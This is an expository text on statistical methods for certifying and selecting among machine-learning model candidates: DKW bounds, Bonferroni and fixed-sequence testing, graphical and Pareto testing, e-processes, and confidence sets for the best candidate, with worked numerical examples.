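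For the 0-1 loss there is a partial solution, because two candidates' losses can differ only on examples where their predictions differ. A team can count those disagreements on unlabelled examples, which are usually cheap, and reserve a small part of δ for the chance that the count is too low. Suppose the true disagreement rate is 1.8%, the team has 20,000 unlabelled examples, and it reserves 0.005 of its δ for 999 comparisons with the representative. The upper bound on the disagreement rate is then about 2.3%, so the team can safely assume a correlation of about 0.87 instead of 0.90. The resulting correction would still be much better than Bonferroni's.

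The theorem also assumes that the team fixes the candidates before scoring any of them. If the team picks each new model after seeing the earlier scores, the bound must cover every model it might have reached. A score on n examples can take n + 1 values, so there are up to $(n+1)^{k-1}$ possible sequences of k models. Mania and colleagues apply their theorem to all the models in these sequences. If a small enough cover exists, the error grows like $\sqrt{k^{1/2}/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, instead of the general $\sqrt{k/n}$. The CIFAR-10 search is evidence that automatic searches visit similar models, but its 20 designs are weak evidence about the size of a cover for everything the search might have tried.

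### Every threshold at once

For thresholds on one score, a classical inequality gives a bound that does not depend on the number of thresholds in the grid. Suppose a language model answers a question when its uncertainty score is at or below a threshold and abstains otherwise, and the loss is 1 when it answers wrongly and 0 otherwise. Let V be the uncertainty score if the model's answer would be wrong, and infinity if it would be right. The loss at threshold λ is then 1 exactly when V ≤ λ. The risk at λ is the probability that V ≤ λ, which is the distribution function F(λ), and the observed risk is the share of calibration examples with V ≤ λ. Bounding the risk at all thresholds therefore means bounding a distribution function everywhere.

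The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality does exactly that. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$F(\lambda) \le \hat F(\lambda) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}} \quad \text{for all } \lambda \text{ at once.}$$

In the running example the margin is 0.027 whether the grid has a thousand thresholds or a million, the same as Hoeffding's inequality gives for one candidate. For comparison, Bonferroni with Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.050 for a thousand thresholds. The two-sided form of the grid-independent bound replaces δ with δ/2 and gives 0.030. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses this form to put a confidence band around an unknown distribution function.

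Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz published the inequality in 1956 without the best constant, which Pascal Massart supplied in 1990 under a mild restriction on the failure probability. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, removed the restriction. His proof also makes it clear why the number of thresholds does not matter. He starts from a high threshold and lowers it, so that examples drop out of the count $n\hat F(\lambda)$. Given how many examples remain at one threshold, the number that remain at a lower one is binomial. For any constant a > 0, the quantity

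$$M(\lambda) = \frac{1}{(1+a)^n}\Big(1+\frac{a}{F(\lambda)}\Big)^{n\hat F(\lambda)}$$

therefore behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Its average is 1 at every threshold, and its expected next value is always its present value. By a standard inequality, such a fortune ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, however many rounds the gambler plays. A fortune that never reaches 1/δ means that the observed share never gets too far above F. Reversing the sign of V gives the opposite direction, which certification needs.

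Comparing 0.027 with 0.050 overstates the advantage of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, because its margin, like Hoeffding's, is the same at every risk and ignores the small variance of rare errors. In the running example it allows 145 errors, while Bonferroni with the exact binomial test allows 149. It allows more errors than exact Bonferroni only on grids of more than about 4,400 thresholds. At a risk limit of 1%, it cannot certify any candidate with 2,000 examples, because even a candidate with no errors gets a bound of 2.7%. The exact Bonferroni test would certify a candidate with up to 4 errors.

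Reeve's main theorem is a sharper, local version. Over any fixed interval of thresholds, the margin only has to be as wide as a standard single-candidate bound requires at the worst threshold in that interval. In the running example, this gives a margin of 0.016 for thresholds with risks of at most 10%, which is enough to certify a candidate with 167 errors. He also gives a version for the whole line, with a margin that narrows as the risk falls but includes an extra logarithmic term. With the best choice of its free constant, this margin would be about 0.028 at a risk of 10%, which is no improvement, but under 0.01 at a risk of 1%.

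If the user fixes α beforehand and errors are nested, the team can apply the uncorrected exact test, with its limit of 177 errors, to every threshold on the grid. Among the thresholds whose true risk exceeds α, the strictest has the fewest errors on any calibration set. Any of them can pass only if the strictest one does, which happens with probability at most δ. Testing candidates in a fixed order uses the same fact. A simultaneous bound has a wider margin, but it is useful when the user wants to see the whole curve before choosing α.

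Nguyen, Pathak and colleagues (2024) showed the need for a correction in *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction*, using a system that lists the objects in a photograph. They chose the threshold that best balanced missed objects against false ones on the calibration images, then reported a bound that is valid only for a threshold fixed in advance. With 300 or 500 calibration images, the share of missed objects exceeded the bound in 14% of runs, above the stated limit of 10%.

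A union bound can combine guarantees for several families of thresholds. With ten unrelated models and a hundred thresholds for each, one would apply the classical inequality to each model with failure probability δ/10. The margin is then 0.036, compared with 0.027 for one model.

### Losses that are not nested indicators

The reduction applies to the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, but users often care about the share of answered questions that are wrong. Loosening the threshold can raise or lower that share, depending on whether the new answers are worse or better than the old ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues assign a loss of α to each abstention, but this doesn't restore the nesting. When a looser threshold leads the model to answer a question it had abstained on, the loss changes from α to 1 if the answer is wrong and to 0 if it is right.

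Nguyen and colleagues bound the ratio by bounding its numerator above and its denominator below simultaneously, splitting δ between the two bounds. This is valid but looser than necessary. Suppose that at some threshold the model answers half of the 2,000 questions and gets 80 of those 1,000 wrong. The numerator is at most 0.04 + 0.030 and the denominator is at least 0.5 − 0.030, so the bound on the error rate is 15%. A Bonferroni correction for a thousand thresholds, applied to the 1,000 answered questions, gives about 12%. With one threshold fixed in advance, the bound is about 9.5%. For error rates among accepted cases, the classical inequality therefore has no advantage over Bonferroni on a grid of this size.

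The inequality does extend to losses that take values between 0 and 1, as long as each example's loss only falls or only rises as the threshold moves. The share of an image's objects that a system misses is such a loss. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the margin

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(e/\delta)}{2n}}$$

covers all thresholds at once, where e is the base of natural logarithms. In the running example it is 0.032, so the more general loss costs 0.005. In their experiments on simulated data and on images, the bound held at every sample size but was very conservative, since it ignores how little some losses vary. They preferred versions based on the bootstrap, which are tighter but only approximately valid. The finite-sample result also covers just one threshold. For losses that move in one direction along several thresholds, they prove only a large-sample approximation.

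If the loss is not monotone, a team can make it so by replacing each example's loss with its running maximum over the thresholds. The new loss is never smaller than the old one, so an upper bound on its average is also an upper bound on the risk. This bound is looser when the individual losses are more erratic. Single examples can jump up and down even when the risk curve is almost monotone, and because the running maximum keeps each example's highest loss so far, its average can be well above the risk. Nguyen and colleagues suggest smoothing the losses by averaging them in small batches before taking the maximum.

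### General uniform bounds

Some bounds from statistical learning theory hold uniformly over a continuous family of predictors and don't require a monotone loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a carefully optimised bound of this type and found that it did consistently worse than Bonferroni, even on a fine grid, where it might be expected to do better. In one simulation they generated losses for 1,000 thresholds on 5,000 examples, with a correlation of 0.9 between the underlying noise at neighbouring thresholds. The risk curve was V-shaped, so only thresholds in the middle were acceptable. At a risk limit of 0.2, Bonferroni certified thresholds up to 0.56 and the uniform bound certified none. In their analysis of false labels on images, the uniform bound was very conservative until the calibration set had around 100,000 examples.

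This happens because proofs of such bounds usually contain their own union bound, taken over every distinct pattern of losses that the family can produce on a sample. For a system that attaches labels from a list of 80, moving the threshold can produce up to 320,001 patterns on a sample of 4,000 images, and the proof needs the count for an even larger sample. A grid of 1,000 thresholds has far fewer tests to correct for. The gap closes when the limit on false labels is loose. When half the labels were allowed to be false, the typical image got three labels under either method.

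The same logarithmic cost appears in *conformal risk control*, a related method that limits the expected loss, averaged over calibration sets, instead of giving a certificate with a stated confidence. It picks the first threshold on the grid at which the average calibration loss, slightly increased to allow for one new example, is at most α. The guarantee holds exactly if the loss is monotone. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, asked what happens when it isn't. For losses between 0 and 1, provided the last threshold has a risk of at most α, they prove that the expected loss exceeds α by at most

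$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m)}{2n}} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\log(2m)}},$$

which is 0.047 for the running example's n and m. A user who wants the full guarantee can subtract this amount from α before choosing the threshold, but then the last threshold must satisfy the lower limit.

They also prove that the dependence on the grid size is unavoidable for this rule. For every α, there are loss distributions under which the rule's expected loss exceeds α by at least a constant times $\sqrt{\log m / n}$, whenever log m is at most n. For example, suppose that the last threshold has no losses and that each of the others has a risk of 0.12, with independent errors. With 2,000 examples and α = 0.10, a given threshold with risk 0.12 passes by chance only about once in 450 times. On a grid of 1,000 thresholds, at least one of them passes in nearly 90% of runs, and the expected loss is about 0.106. The lower bound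 applies to this selection rule, so a different rule might do better.

The excess does not depend on the grid size m if the losses are monotone or smooth. With monotone losses there is no excess. Losses are smooth if moving the threshold by a small amount changes each example's loss by at most a constant K times that amount. The proof for smooth losses compares the real grid with a coarse one of N points and uses smoothness to bound how much the loss changes between those points. The smooth bound is noticeably tighter than the general one only on very fine grids. If K times the length of the threshold range is 1, then with 2,000 examples the smooth bound is 0.046, while the general bound for a grid of 1,000 thresholds is 0.047. With a million thresholds, the general bound rises to 0.062 and the smooth bound stays at 0.046.

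Smoothness also excludes the 0-1 loss, which most certificates concern. This loss jumps from 0 to 1 as the threshold passes an example's score, however small the step. But neighbouring thresholds have a low disagreement rate, the condition a similarity cover uses.

Aldirawi and colleagues tested their correction on object detection, with 200 thresholds, 2,500 calibration images and a limit of 0.33 on a loss that combined missed objects with a penalty for long lists. Over 3,000 random splits, the loss on 800 test images exceeded the limit in about 48% of runs for the uncorrected rule, roughly as expected from a method that controls only the average. This fell to about 1% with their explicit correction for the grid and about 2% with the running maximum, which forces the loss to be monotone. The lists averaged 5.1 objects for the uncorrected rule, 8.7 for the corrected rule and 12.6 for the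 running maximum. However, the theorem does not cover this experiment, because the measured loss at the last threshold, about 0.32, was above the corrected limit of about 0.29.

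## Testing candidates in a fixed order, or screening them first

The corrections described so far make the test stricter for every candidate on the grid. A team that can rank the candidates beforehand by how likely they are to pass can instead test them in that order, each at the full level δ, as long as it stops at the first failure.

### Fixed-sequence testing

The procedure comes from clinical trials, and Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend it for certification.

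1. Before looking at the calibration set, list the candidates from most to least likely to pass.
2. Test the first candidate at level δ. If its p-value is above δ, stop and certify nothing.
3. Otherwise certify it and test the next candidate, again at level δ.
4. Stop at the first p-value above δ, and certify only the candidates before it.

Suppose some candidates on the list have a risk above α, and let b be the first of them. Because the team fixed the order in advance, b does not depend on the calibration data. The procedure cannot certify any bad candidate unless it certifies b, which requires b's p-value to be at or below δ. This happens with probability at most δ, so the probability of a false certificate is also at most δ, and no union bound is needed. The argument holds for any dependence between the candidates and a list of any length, even if the order is badly chosen.

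In the running example, fixed-order testing passes a candidate with up to 177 errors, the same limit as for a single predictor fixed in advance, while Bonferroni allows 149. But it tests a candidate only if every earlier one has passed. A candidate with a true risk of 0.08 passes about 92% of the time. If their errors were independent, ten such candidates at the start of the list would all pass only about 45% of the time, and a hundred would all pass less than once in a thousand runs.

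Strong correlation removes most of this problem. If the hundred candidates made nearly the same mistakes, they would pass or fail together, and the procedure would get through all of them nearly 92% of the time. On a fine grid of thresholds, moving to the next candidate usually changes the error count by at most one, so the p-values change gradually. It also helps if the risk changes smoothly along the list, because the first candidates then have risks far below α and pass easily, and the p-values approach δ only near the point where the team would want to stop anyway.

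Under these conditions the procedure uses almost all of δ. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that its family-wise error rate equals the probability that b's p-value is at most δ. That probability is strictly an upper bound, because the procedure might stop before it reaches b, but it nearly equals the error rate when the earlier candidates have much lower risks.

### When the risk only rises

If the risk never falls as the threshold loosens, the right order is from strict to lenient. Every acceptable threshold then comes before every unacceptable one, so the procedure never has to get past a bad candidate to reach a good one.

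Fixed-sequence testing does not need a grid of thresholds. An earlier method, *risk-controlling prediction sets*, computes an upper confidence bound at every threshold in a continuous range and loosens the threshold for as long as the bound stays below α. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this is essentially fixed-sequence testing. The threshold at which the true risk crosses α is fixed, so the method can loosen the threshold past that point only if the bound there fails.

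Testing in a fixed order requires a weaker assumption than the nested errors of the previous section, which let a team test all the thresholds at level δ in any order. If the risk is monotone but the errors aren't nested, a lenient bad threshold might pass by luck even though the strictest bad one fails, so the team has to test from strictest to most lenient and stop at the first failure.

Fixed-sequence testing remains valid when the risk is not monotone, because its guarantee holds for any order fixed in advance. The MAPIE software documentation, in *Split Fixed Sequence Testing for Precision Control under Multiple Testing*, describes the plain procedure as inapplicable to such risks, which is too strict. A non-monotone risk can reduce power, however, because testing stops at the first failure and may never reach a good threshold that comes after a bad one.

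### Several starting points, and graphs

A team that does not know where on the grid the good candidates are can start in several places. With s starting points, it runs the procedure from each at level δ/s, and the union bound over the s runs gives the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest a coarse grid of 20 to 100 starting points. In the running example, the normal approximation allows about 162 errors with 20 starting points and 156 with 100, compared with 148 for Bonferroni over all thousand candidates. The 162 errors are close to the 165 that a correlation-aware correction allows at ρ = 0.9, and the procedure needs no estimate of the correlation. However, if a cluster of good candidates contains no starting point, a run can reach it only through the candidate just before it, and that candidate is probably bad.

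*Sequential graphical testing*, which Frank Bretz and colleagues developed for clinical trials, generalises all of these procedures. The team divides δ among the candidates and tests each at its own share. Weighted arrows between candidates determine where a candidate's share goes if it passes, and the weights on the arrows leaving any candidate add up to at most 1. When a candidate passes, the team certifies it, redistributes its share along the arrows, and tests the remaining candidates again at their new shares.

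For example, three candidates could share an error budget of δ = 0.05, with A starting at 0.03, B at 0.02 and C at zero. If A passes, half of its budget goes to B and half to C. If B or C passes, its whole budget goes to the other of the two.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.045 |
| Budget at the start | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Budget after A passes | | 0.035 | 0.015 |
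| Budget after B passes | | | 0.050 |

At the start only A passes. Adding A's 0.015 to B's budget raises it to 0.035, so B passes too. C is then tested at the full 0.05 and also passes. Bonferroni, which tests each candidate at 0.0167, would certify only A, and so would Holm's method.

Fixed-sequence testing in the order A, B, C would also certify all three here. The graph helps when B fails its test. If B's p-value were 0.2 and C's 0.012, the fixed sequence would stop at B, but the graph would still certify C, whose budget is 0.015.

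When candidate i leaves the graph, the team also has to reconnect the arrows that ran through it. The new weight from k to j is

$$g_{kj} \leftarrow \frac{g_{kj} + g_{ki}\,g_{ij}}{1 - g_{ki}\,g_{ik}}.$$

The numerator adds the route from k to j through i, and the denominator accounts for budget that would have gone from k to i and straight back. Bonferroni is the graph with no arrows. In Holm's method, every candidate starts with δ/m and shares its budget equally among the others. In fixed-sequence testing, the first candidate starts with all of δ, and each candidate passes its whole budget to the next.

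To see why the guarantee holds, suppose that all the good candidates have passed and their budgets have been redistributed. The bad candidates' shares then add up to at most δ and depend only on the graph. A candidate's budget never falls while it remains in the graph, so until the first false certificate, no bad candidate's budget exceeds this final share. By the union bound, the probability of any false certificate is at most δ.

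Angelopoulos and colleagues used graphical testing to choose two thresholds. One determines whether an image is too unusual to classify, and the other determines how many labels to list for the rest. They wanted to reject at most 5% of ordinary images and omit the true label from at most 1% of the lists, with δ = 0.1. The grid had about a million pairs of thresholds, so Bonferroni would have had to test each pair at a level of one in ten million. They calibrated on 8,000 images from CIFAR-10. Over 1,000 random splits, the thresholds chosen by graphical testing broke a limit about 10% of the time, which is the rate δ allows. The system also flagged more than 99% of images from a different dataset as unusual.

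### The Learn then Test experiments

The paper that introduced Learn then Test has the most direct comparisons of the procedures. In one experiment, a neural network gives each photograph in the MS COCO dataset a probability for each of 80 kinds of object, and the system outputs every label whose probability is above a threshold. The risk is the expected share of false labels in the output. It needn't be monotone in the threshold, but it is zero at a threshold of 1, where the system outputs nothing, so fixed-order testing starts there and moves down.

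Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated on 4,000 images and measured the share of false labels on another 1,000, with α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, over 100 random splits. All the procedures controlled the risk, and fixed-sequence testing used almost all of the allowed failure probability. The gain in useful output was modest at α = 0.5, the setting for which they list label-set sizes. The median was three labels for both Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing, but fixed-sequence testing raised the 75th percentile from four labels to five and the 99th from 11 to 12. The multi-start version did no better than Bonferroni.

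The second experiment tested an ImageNet classifier that may abstain, with 30,000 photographs for calibration and 20,000 for evaluation. The limit on the error rate among answered images was 15%, with δ = 0.1 and again 100 splits. The best testing procedure was again essentially tight, while the uniform bound from learning theory was very conservative and led to more abstentions. In a third experiment, a model predicted households' medical expenses and abstained when it expected a large error. The tighter control of fixed-sequence testing reduced abstentions by just over five percentage points.

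These gains are smaller than one might expect from the running example, because the calibration sets are larger and the Bonferroni margin shrinks as n grows. Fixed-sequence testing also did well in the patient-screening study, selecting more patients than the simulated band unless calibration data were scarce.

### Learning the order from separate data

When there are several settings to tune, the candidates often have no natural order. Angelopoulos and colleagues propose *split fixed-sequence testing*, which uses one part of the calibration set to choose the order and the rest to run the tests. The tests stay valid because the order does not depend on the examples that produce their p-values. To choose the order, they compute a p-value for each risk on the first part. Then, for each of a series of values from 0 to 1, they pick the candidate whose p-values all come closest to that value.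 The resulting order runs from safe candidates to doubtful ones and keeps the different risks about equally close to their limits.

MAPIE gives a worked example on simulated data with 100 thresholds and 500 calibration examples. The goal is a precision of at least 0.8 (at most 20% of positive predictions wrong) with 90% confidence. The split method uses 30% of the calibration examples to learn the testing order.

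| Method | Thresholds certified | Lowest certified threshold | Precision on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking threshold, no correction | n/a | n/a | 0.769 |
| Bonferroni | 50 | 0.495 | 0.856 |
| Holm | 53 | 0.465 | 0.855 |
| Split fixed sequence | 38 | 0.356 | 0.815 |

The split method tests only the thresholds on its path, and it certified the fewest. It still gave the most useful result because it certified the lowest threshold, which finds more of the true positives. The documentation's closing remark that this method typically certifies the largest set does not match its own example, and a large set is of little use to a team that deploys one candidate. This is a single run on one dataset, so it illustrates the method but gives little evidence about its average gain.

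*Pareto testing* also accounts for what the user wants besides safety. In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) wanted to speed up a language model while limiting its loss of accuracy. They estimate each candidate's risks and computation on the first part of the data, and keep only the candidates on the *Pareto frontier*, those that no other candidate beats on all counts. They order these by p-value, still using the first part, and run fixed-sequence testing on the second part. They then pick the certified candidate that needs the least computation.

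Dropping the dominated candidates matters because an order based on p-values alone ignores cost. When several candidates have similar accuracy but very different costs, the procedure could test many that nobody would deploy, and each test has some chance of stopping it.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues evaluated Pareto testing on BERT, a 12-layer language model, with five text-classification tasks. They combined 18 settings for skipping attention heads, 20 for dropping words from the input and 18 for stopping at an early layer, which gave 6,480 candidates. The limit on lost accuracy ranged from 2.5 to 20 percentage points, with δ = 0.1, and they averaged results over 50 to 100 random splits. At every limit and on every task, Pareto testing found a certified model that needed less computation than those found by split fixed-sequence testing or a three-dimensional graph. The graph did well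 at strict limits but often fell behind at looser ones, probably because its tests were spread over too much of the grid. An optimiser can also find the candidates on the frontier without an exhaustive search, and 50 evaluations already gave reasonable results. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026) applies the same procedure to locating several sound sources.

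Farzaneh and Simeone illustrate Pareto testing with a wireless scheduler that must meet delay limits for two classes of user. Testing only the first limit led to violations of the second in 83% of runs, and testing only the second led to violations of the first in 87%, while Pareto testing met both. This shows that a team must test every limit it cares about, but it isn't evidence for testing candidates in order, because Bonferroni applied to the larger of each candidate's two p-values would also have protected both limits.

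They also describe an extension that replaces the single list with a graph of expected reliability, learned partly from prior knowledge. In a test on 100 prompts for classifying film reviews, with 1,000 examples for learning the graph and 1,000 for testing, the extension found shorter acceptable prompts than Pareto testing did. But it gives a weaker guarantee, because it controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of bad candidates among the certified ones. If one in ten certified prompts were always bad, the false discovery rate would be 10%, but a user who always deployed the shortest prompt might deploy a bad one every time.

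### Choosing on one half and certifying on the other

The simplest use of separate data is to choose one candidate on half of the calibration set and test only that candidate on the other half. The test needs no correction, because the choice did not use the second half. The guarantee is exact for any number of candidates and any dependence between them.

Screening first leaves fewer examples for testing. With 1,000 examples instead of 2,000, the standard error is √2 times as large, so the margin of 1.645 standard errors equals 2.33 full-sample standard errors. Bonferroni on the full sample would need that margin for only five candidates.

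The table compares this with the corrections for a grid of a thousand candidates and shows how often a candidate with a true risk of 0.08 passes. The rows for split data assume the team chose this candidate in the first stage.

| Method | Margin, in full-sample standard errors | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, fixed in advance | 1.645 | 92% |
| Choose on 500 examples, certify on 1,500 | 1.90 | 84% |
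| Choose on 1,000, certify on 1,000 | 2.33 | 70% |
| All 2,000 examples, correction for ρ = 0.9 | 2.60 | 67% |
| All 2,000 examples, Bonferroni | 3.89 | 19% |

Choosing on less data makes the team more likely to pick a worse candidate, by an amount that depends on how correlated the candidates' losses are. Suppose two candidates have risks of 0.08 and 0.09. If their errors are independent, the worse one looks better about 21% of the time with 1,000 examples and 13% with 2,000. If their losses have a correlation of 0.9, most of the noise cancels, and the worse one looks better less than 1% of the time with 1,000 examples. Candidates with strongly correlated losses are therefore easy to rank on a small sample, which leaves more data for the certificate. Ranking a thousand candidates is harder than ranking two, but picking the worse of two nearly equal candidates adds little risk.

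Splitting has two practical drawbacks. The result depends on how the examples are split, and a team that tries several random splits and keeps the one that works reintroduces the selection problem. Also, if the chosen candidate fails, the team cannot try another. If it passes, the team can test a second choice at the full level δ, provided it wrote down the order after the first stage and before the second. A team that wants the cheapest acceptable candidate should therefore put a safe one first and cheaper ones after it, which is again split fixed-sequence testing.

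### Testing in rounds

All these methods assume that the size of the calibration set is fixed in advance. A team that checks ordinary p-values after every batch of data and stops when one looks good has many chances to certify a bad candidate by luck, even if it tests only one. King's College London (2025), in a post about its researchers' work on *adaptive Learn then Test*, describes the fixed size as a serious limitation when testing is expensive. For example, measuring the delay of one setting of the wireless schedulers in *Conformal Calibration* (2025) may take a large network simulation or a field trial.

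Zecchin and colleagues replace the p-values with *e-processes*, which work like a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and bets that a candidate's risk is below α. After each loss L, the wealth is multiplied by

$$1 + \mu\,(\alpha - L),$$

where μ, between 0 and 1/(1 − α), is the size of the bet and may depend on earlier results. If the candidate's risk exceeds α, the average factor is below 1, so the game is unfavourable and the wealth ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The team can therefore look after every example and stop whenever it likes. One divided by the highest wealth so far is a p-value that stays valid at any stopping time.

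The adaptive method then works in rounds.

1. Use the current wealth of all candidates to decide which of them to test next, for example mostly the most promising ones and occasionally others at random.
2. Evaluate those candidates on new data and update their wealth. They may all share the same examples.
3. Turn the wealth into p-values and apply a procedure such as Bonferroni or Holm.
4. Stop when enough candidates have passed or the budget runs out.

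E-processes allow repeated looks at the data, but the team still has to correct for the number of candidates. With Bonferroni and a thousand candidates, the wealth must reach 20,000 instead of 20. For a candidate with a true risk of 0.05, α = 0.10 and the best fixed bet, reaching 20 takes about 180 examples and reaching 20,000 takes about 590. Since 590 is far below 2,000, a team that collects labels as it goes could stop early. For a candidate with a true risk of 0.08, reaching 20,000 takes about 4,200 examples.

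If the 2,000 labels already exist, stopping early saves no labels, and the p-values are larger. A candidate with 160 errors has an exact binomial p-value of about 0.0012. Its final wealth under the best fixed bet is about 114, which gives a p-value of about 0.0088, roughly seven times larger because the test allows stopping at any time. Choosing which candidates to test doesn't save labels either if the team can easily score every candidate on each labelled example. It does save evaluations, which matters when each one requires a separate trial.

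Zecchin and colleagues tested the method on two problems where evaluations come in rounds. The first was choosing control policies learned from recorded data, which then need testing in the real environment, and the second was choosing prompts for a language model. In both, the adaptive method matched the performance of Learn then Test with a fraction of the testing rounds.

### When the procedure stops at once

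Farzaneh and Simeone warn that if unreliable candidates come early in a fixed order, testing stops before it reaches the reliable ones. The guarantee still holds, but the team gets no certificate. This can happen even when the order looks sensible.

One reason a fixed order can fail is that the first candidate has too little data. Suppose the limit applies to the error rate among answered questions, and the order begins with the strictest threshold because its answers should be the most accurate. If that threshold accepts only 20 of the 2,000 calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value at α = 0.10 is $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12. This is above α, so the procedure stops there even if the model made no mistakes, and it never tests a later threshold that accepts 500 examples and might have passed easily. A fixed order failed in this way in the study of intensive-care alarms.

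Assigning a loss of α to each abstention makes this worse. If a model answers a share r of the questions, all correctly, its average loss is α(1 − r), which is barely below α when r is small. With the p-value that Angelopoulos and colleagues use, a flawless model would have to answer about 14% of the questions to pass in the running example, and about 2.5% in the ImageNet experiment. An exact binomial test on the answered questions alone is also valid, and a flawless model needs only 29 answers to pass it.

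The other cause is a high risk at the start of the sequence. A model may be wrong on some of its most confident cases, for instance because of mislabelled examples, and the strictest threshold then has a higher error rate than more lenient ones. In the earlier simulation with a V-shaped risk curve, fixed-sequence testing reached the same threshold as Bonferroni at a risk limit of 0.2 but certified nothing at a limit of 0.1.

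To avoid the first problem, a team can use unlabelled examples to find a threshold that accepts enough cases, then start there. For the second, it can use several starting points, a graph that reserves some budget for later candidates, or an order learned from separate data. Each of these gives up some of the advantage of testing at the full δ or on the full calibration set.

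## Finding the best candidate instead of a good enough one

A certificate shows that a candidate's risk is at most α, but not that the candidate beats the others on the grid. A team choosing between two versions of a model may care more about that comparison. Correlation between the candidates' losses helps much more with comparing them than with certifying them.

### Paired differences

To compare two candidates, the team subtracts one's loss from the other's on each calibration example and averages the differences. Examples with equal losses contribute zero. If the two candidates have equal risk, the variance of the difference on one example is the disagreement rate d, as shown earlier, so the average difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{d/n}$.

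In the running example, two candidates with a risk of 0.10 and a loss correlation of 0.9 differ on 1.8% of examples, so the standard error of their estimated risk difference is $\sqrt{0.018/2000} \approx 0.0030$. If their errors were independent, they would differ on 18% of examples and the standard error would be about 0.0095. A one-sided test at the 5% level can therefore reject a candidate that makes about 10 more errors than its rival, whereas it would require about 31 more if the errors were independent.

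The sampling error that two candidates share cancels when the team subtracts one's error rate from the other's, but certification compares each candidate with a fixed limit, so the shared error remains. On a grid of a thousand candidates, correlation lowers the critical value from 3.89 to 2.60, but each candidate's estimated error rate still has a standard error of 0.0067.

A team can lose this advantage by computing a separate 95% interval for each candidate and looking for intervals that don't overlap. In the example, the error counts would have to differ by about 53 for the intervals to separate. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, explains that this method is too conservative because it compares the most optimistic value for one candidate with the most pessimistic value for the other, and the two rarely occur together when the losses are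 positively correlated.

### A confidence set for the best candidate

With many candidates, there is seldom enough data to identify the best one. Statisticians usually report a confidence set instead, a list that contains the lowest-risk candidate with probability at least 1 − δ. They call this problem *argmin inference*. *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference* (Kim and Ramdas, 2025) gives one construction, which does the following for each candidate r.

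1. Split the calibration set into two halves. On one half, find the rival that seems to have the greatest advantage over r.
2. On the other half, run a one-sided paired test of whether r has a higher risk than that rival, at the full level δ.
3. Drop r if the test finds it worse. Otherwise keep it.

The method needs no correction for the number of rivals, just as a team needs none when it chooses a candidate on one half of the data and certifies it on the other. It also needs no correction for running a thousand such tests, because the guarantee fails only if the best candidate is dropped, and only that candidate's own test can drop it.

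The guarantee doesn't limit how many poor candidates stay on the list, so a list of the whole grid would satisfy it trivially. It also doesn't imply that any particular candidate on the list is probably the best.

When several candidates tie for best, a set could be required to contain, with probability 1 − δ, at least one winner, any given winner, or all the winners at once. Kim and Ramdas aim for the second. When they simulated 20 tied winners, their set held 19 candidates on average but contained all 20 winners only about 60% of the time. To cover all the winners at once, they run every test at level δ/m, or divide δ by the number of candidates that survive a preliminary screen.

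### From the Reality Check to argmin inference

Some early methods assumed independence. Kim and Ramdas trace the problem to work from the 1950s and 1960s on selecting among normal populations, and a 1995 refinement still required independent coordinates.

Competing forecasts of the same series tend to go wrong together, so economists had to deal with dependence. In 2000, Halbert White proposed the *Reality Check*, which tests whether the best of many forecasting models really beats a benchmark, using the largest average advantage over the benchmark as its statistic. To find the cut-off, White resampled whole blocks of time periods for all the models at once, which preserves the correlations between models and over time. He calculated the cut-off as if every model tied the benchmark, so adding poor, noisy models raises it and makes real improvements harder to detect. Peter Hansen's *test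 for superior predictive ability* (2005) reduced this problem by standardising each model's advantage and largely ignoring models that are clearly worse than the benchmark.

In 2011, Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason introduced the *model confidence set*, which doesn't need a benchmark model. The procedure starts with all the models and uses a bootstrap of the loss differences to test whether they are equally good. If the test rejects that hypothesis, the procedure drops the worst model and tests the rest again. The goal is to keep every model tied for best.

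Kim and Ramdas report a gap in the proof and credit Johanna Ziegel with pointing it out. The original conditions require the test to be valid for each fixed subset of models, but the procedure applies the test to subsets chosen using the data. The step-down methods described earlier avoid this gap because their proofs involve only one fixed set, the set of all bad candidates.

Lei's *cross-validation with confidence* (2020) tests each candidate against all its rivals through paired differences. It compares the largest standardised difference with a cut-off simulated from the estimated correlations, much as the multiplier bootstrap does. Lei also suggests choosing the simplest of the candidates that the test does not reject, which counteracts ordinary cross-validation's tendency to pick models that are slightly too complex.

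This method uses dependence in two ways. Pairing the candidates' losses shrinks the standard error of their differences, which provides nearly all the gain, and simulating the cut-off accounts for correlation among those differences. If every two candidates have the same loss correlation, the differences between one candidate and its rivals have a correlation of one half, because they all include that candidate's losses. The simulated cut-off for 999 rivals is then about 3.53, only slightly below Bonferroni's 3.89, however similar the candidates are.

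Two later approaches avoid a cut-off that grows with the number of rivals. Zhang, Lee and Lei (2024), in *Winners with Confidence*, compare each candidate with a weighted average of its rivals, giving exponentially more weight to rivals with low losses. They compute the weights for each example from other examples. Changing one example can change which rival is best, but it changes the weighted average only a little, and this stability makes the test statistic approximately normal. The split-sample test of Kim and Ramdas uses a single rival instead. Takatsu and Kuchibhotla (2025), in *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization*, developed a related construction in parallel, as a special case of a general method for finding the minimum of an unknown function.

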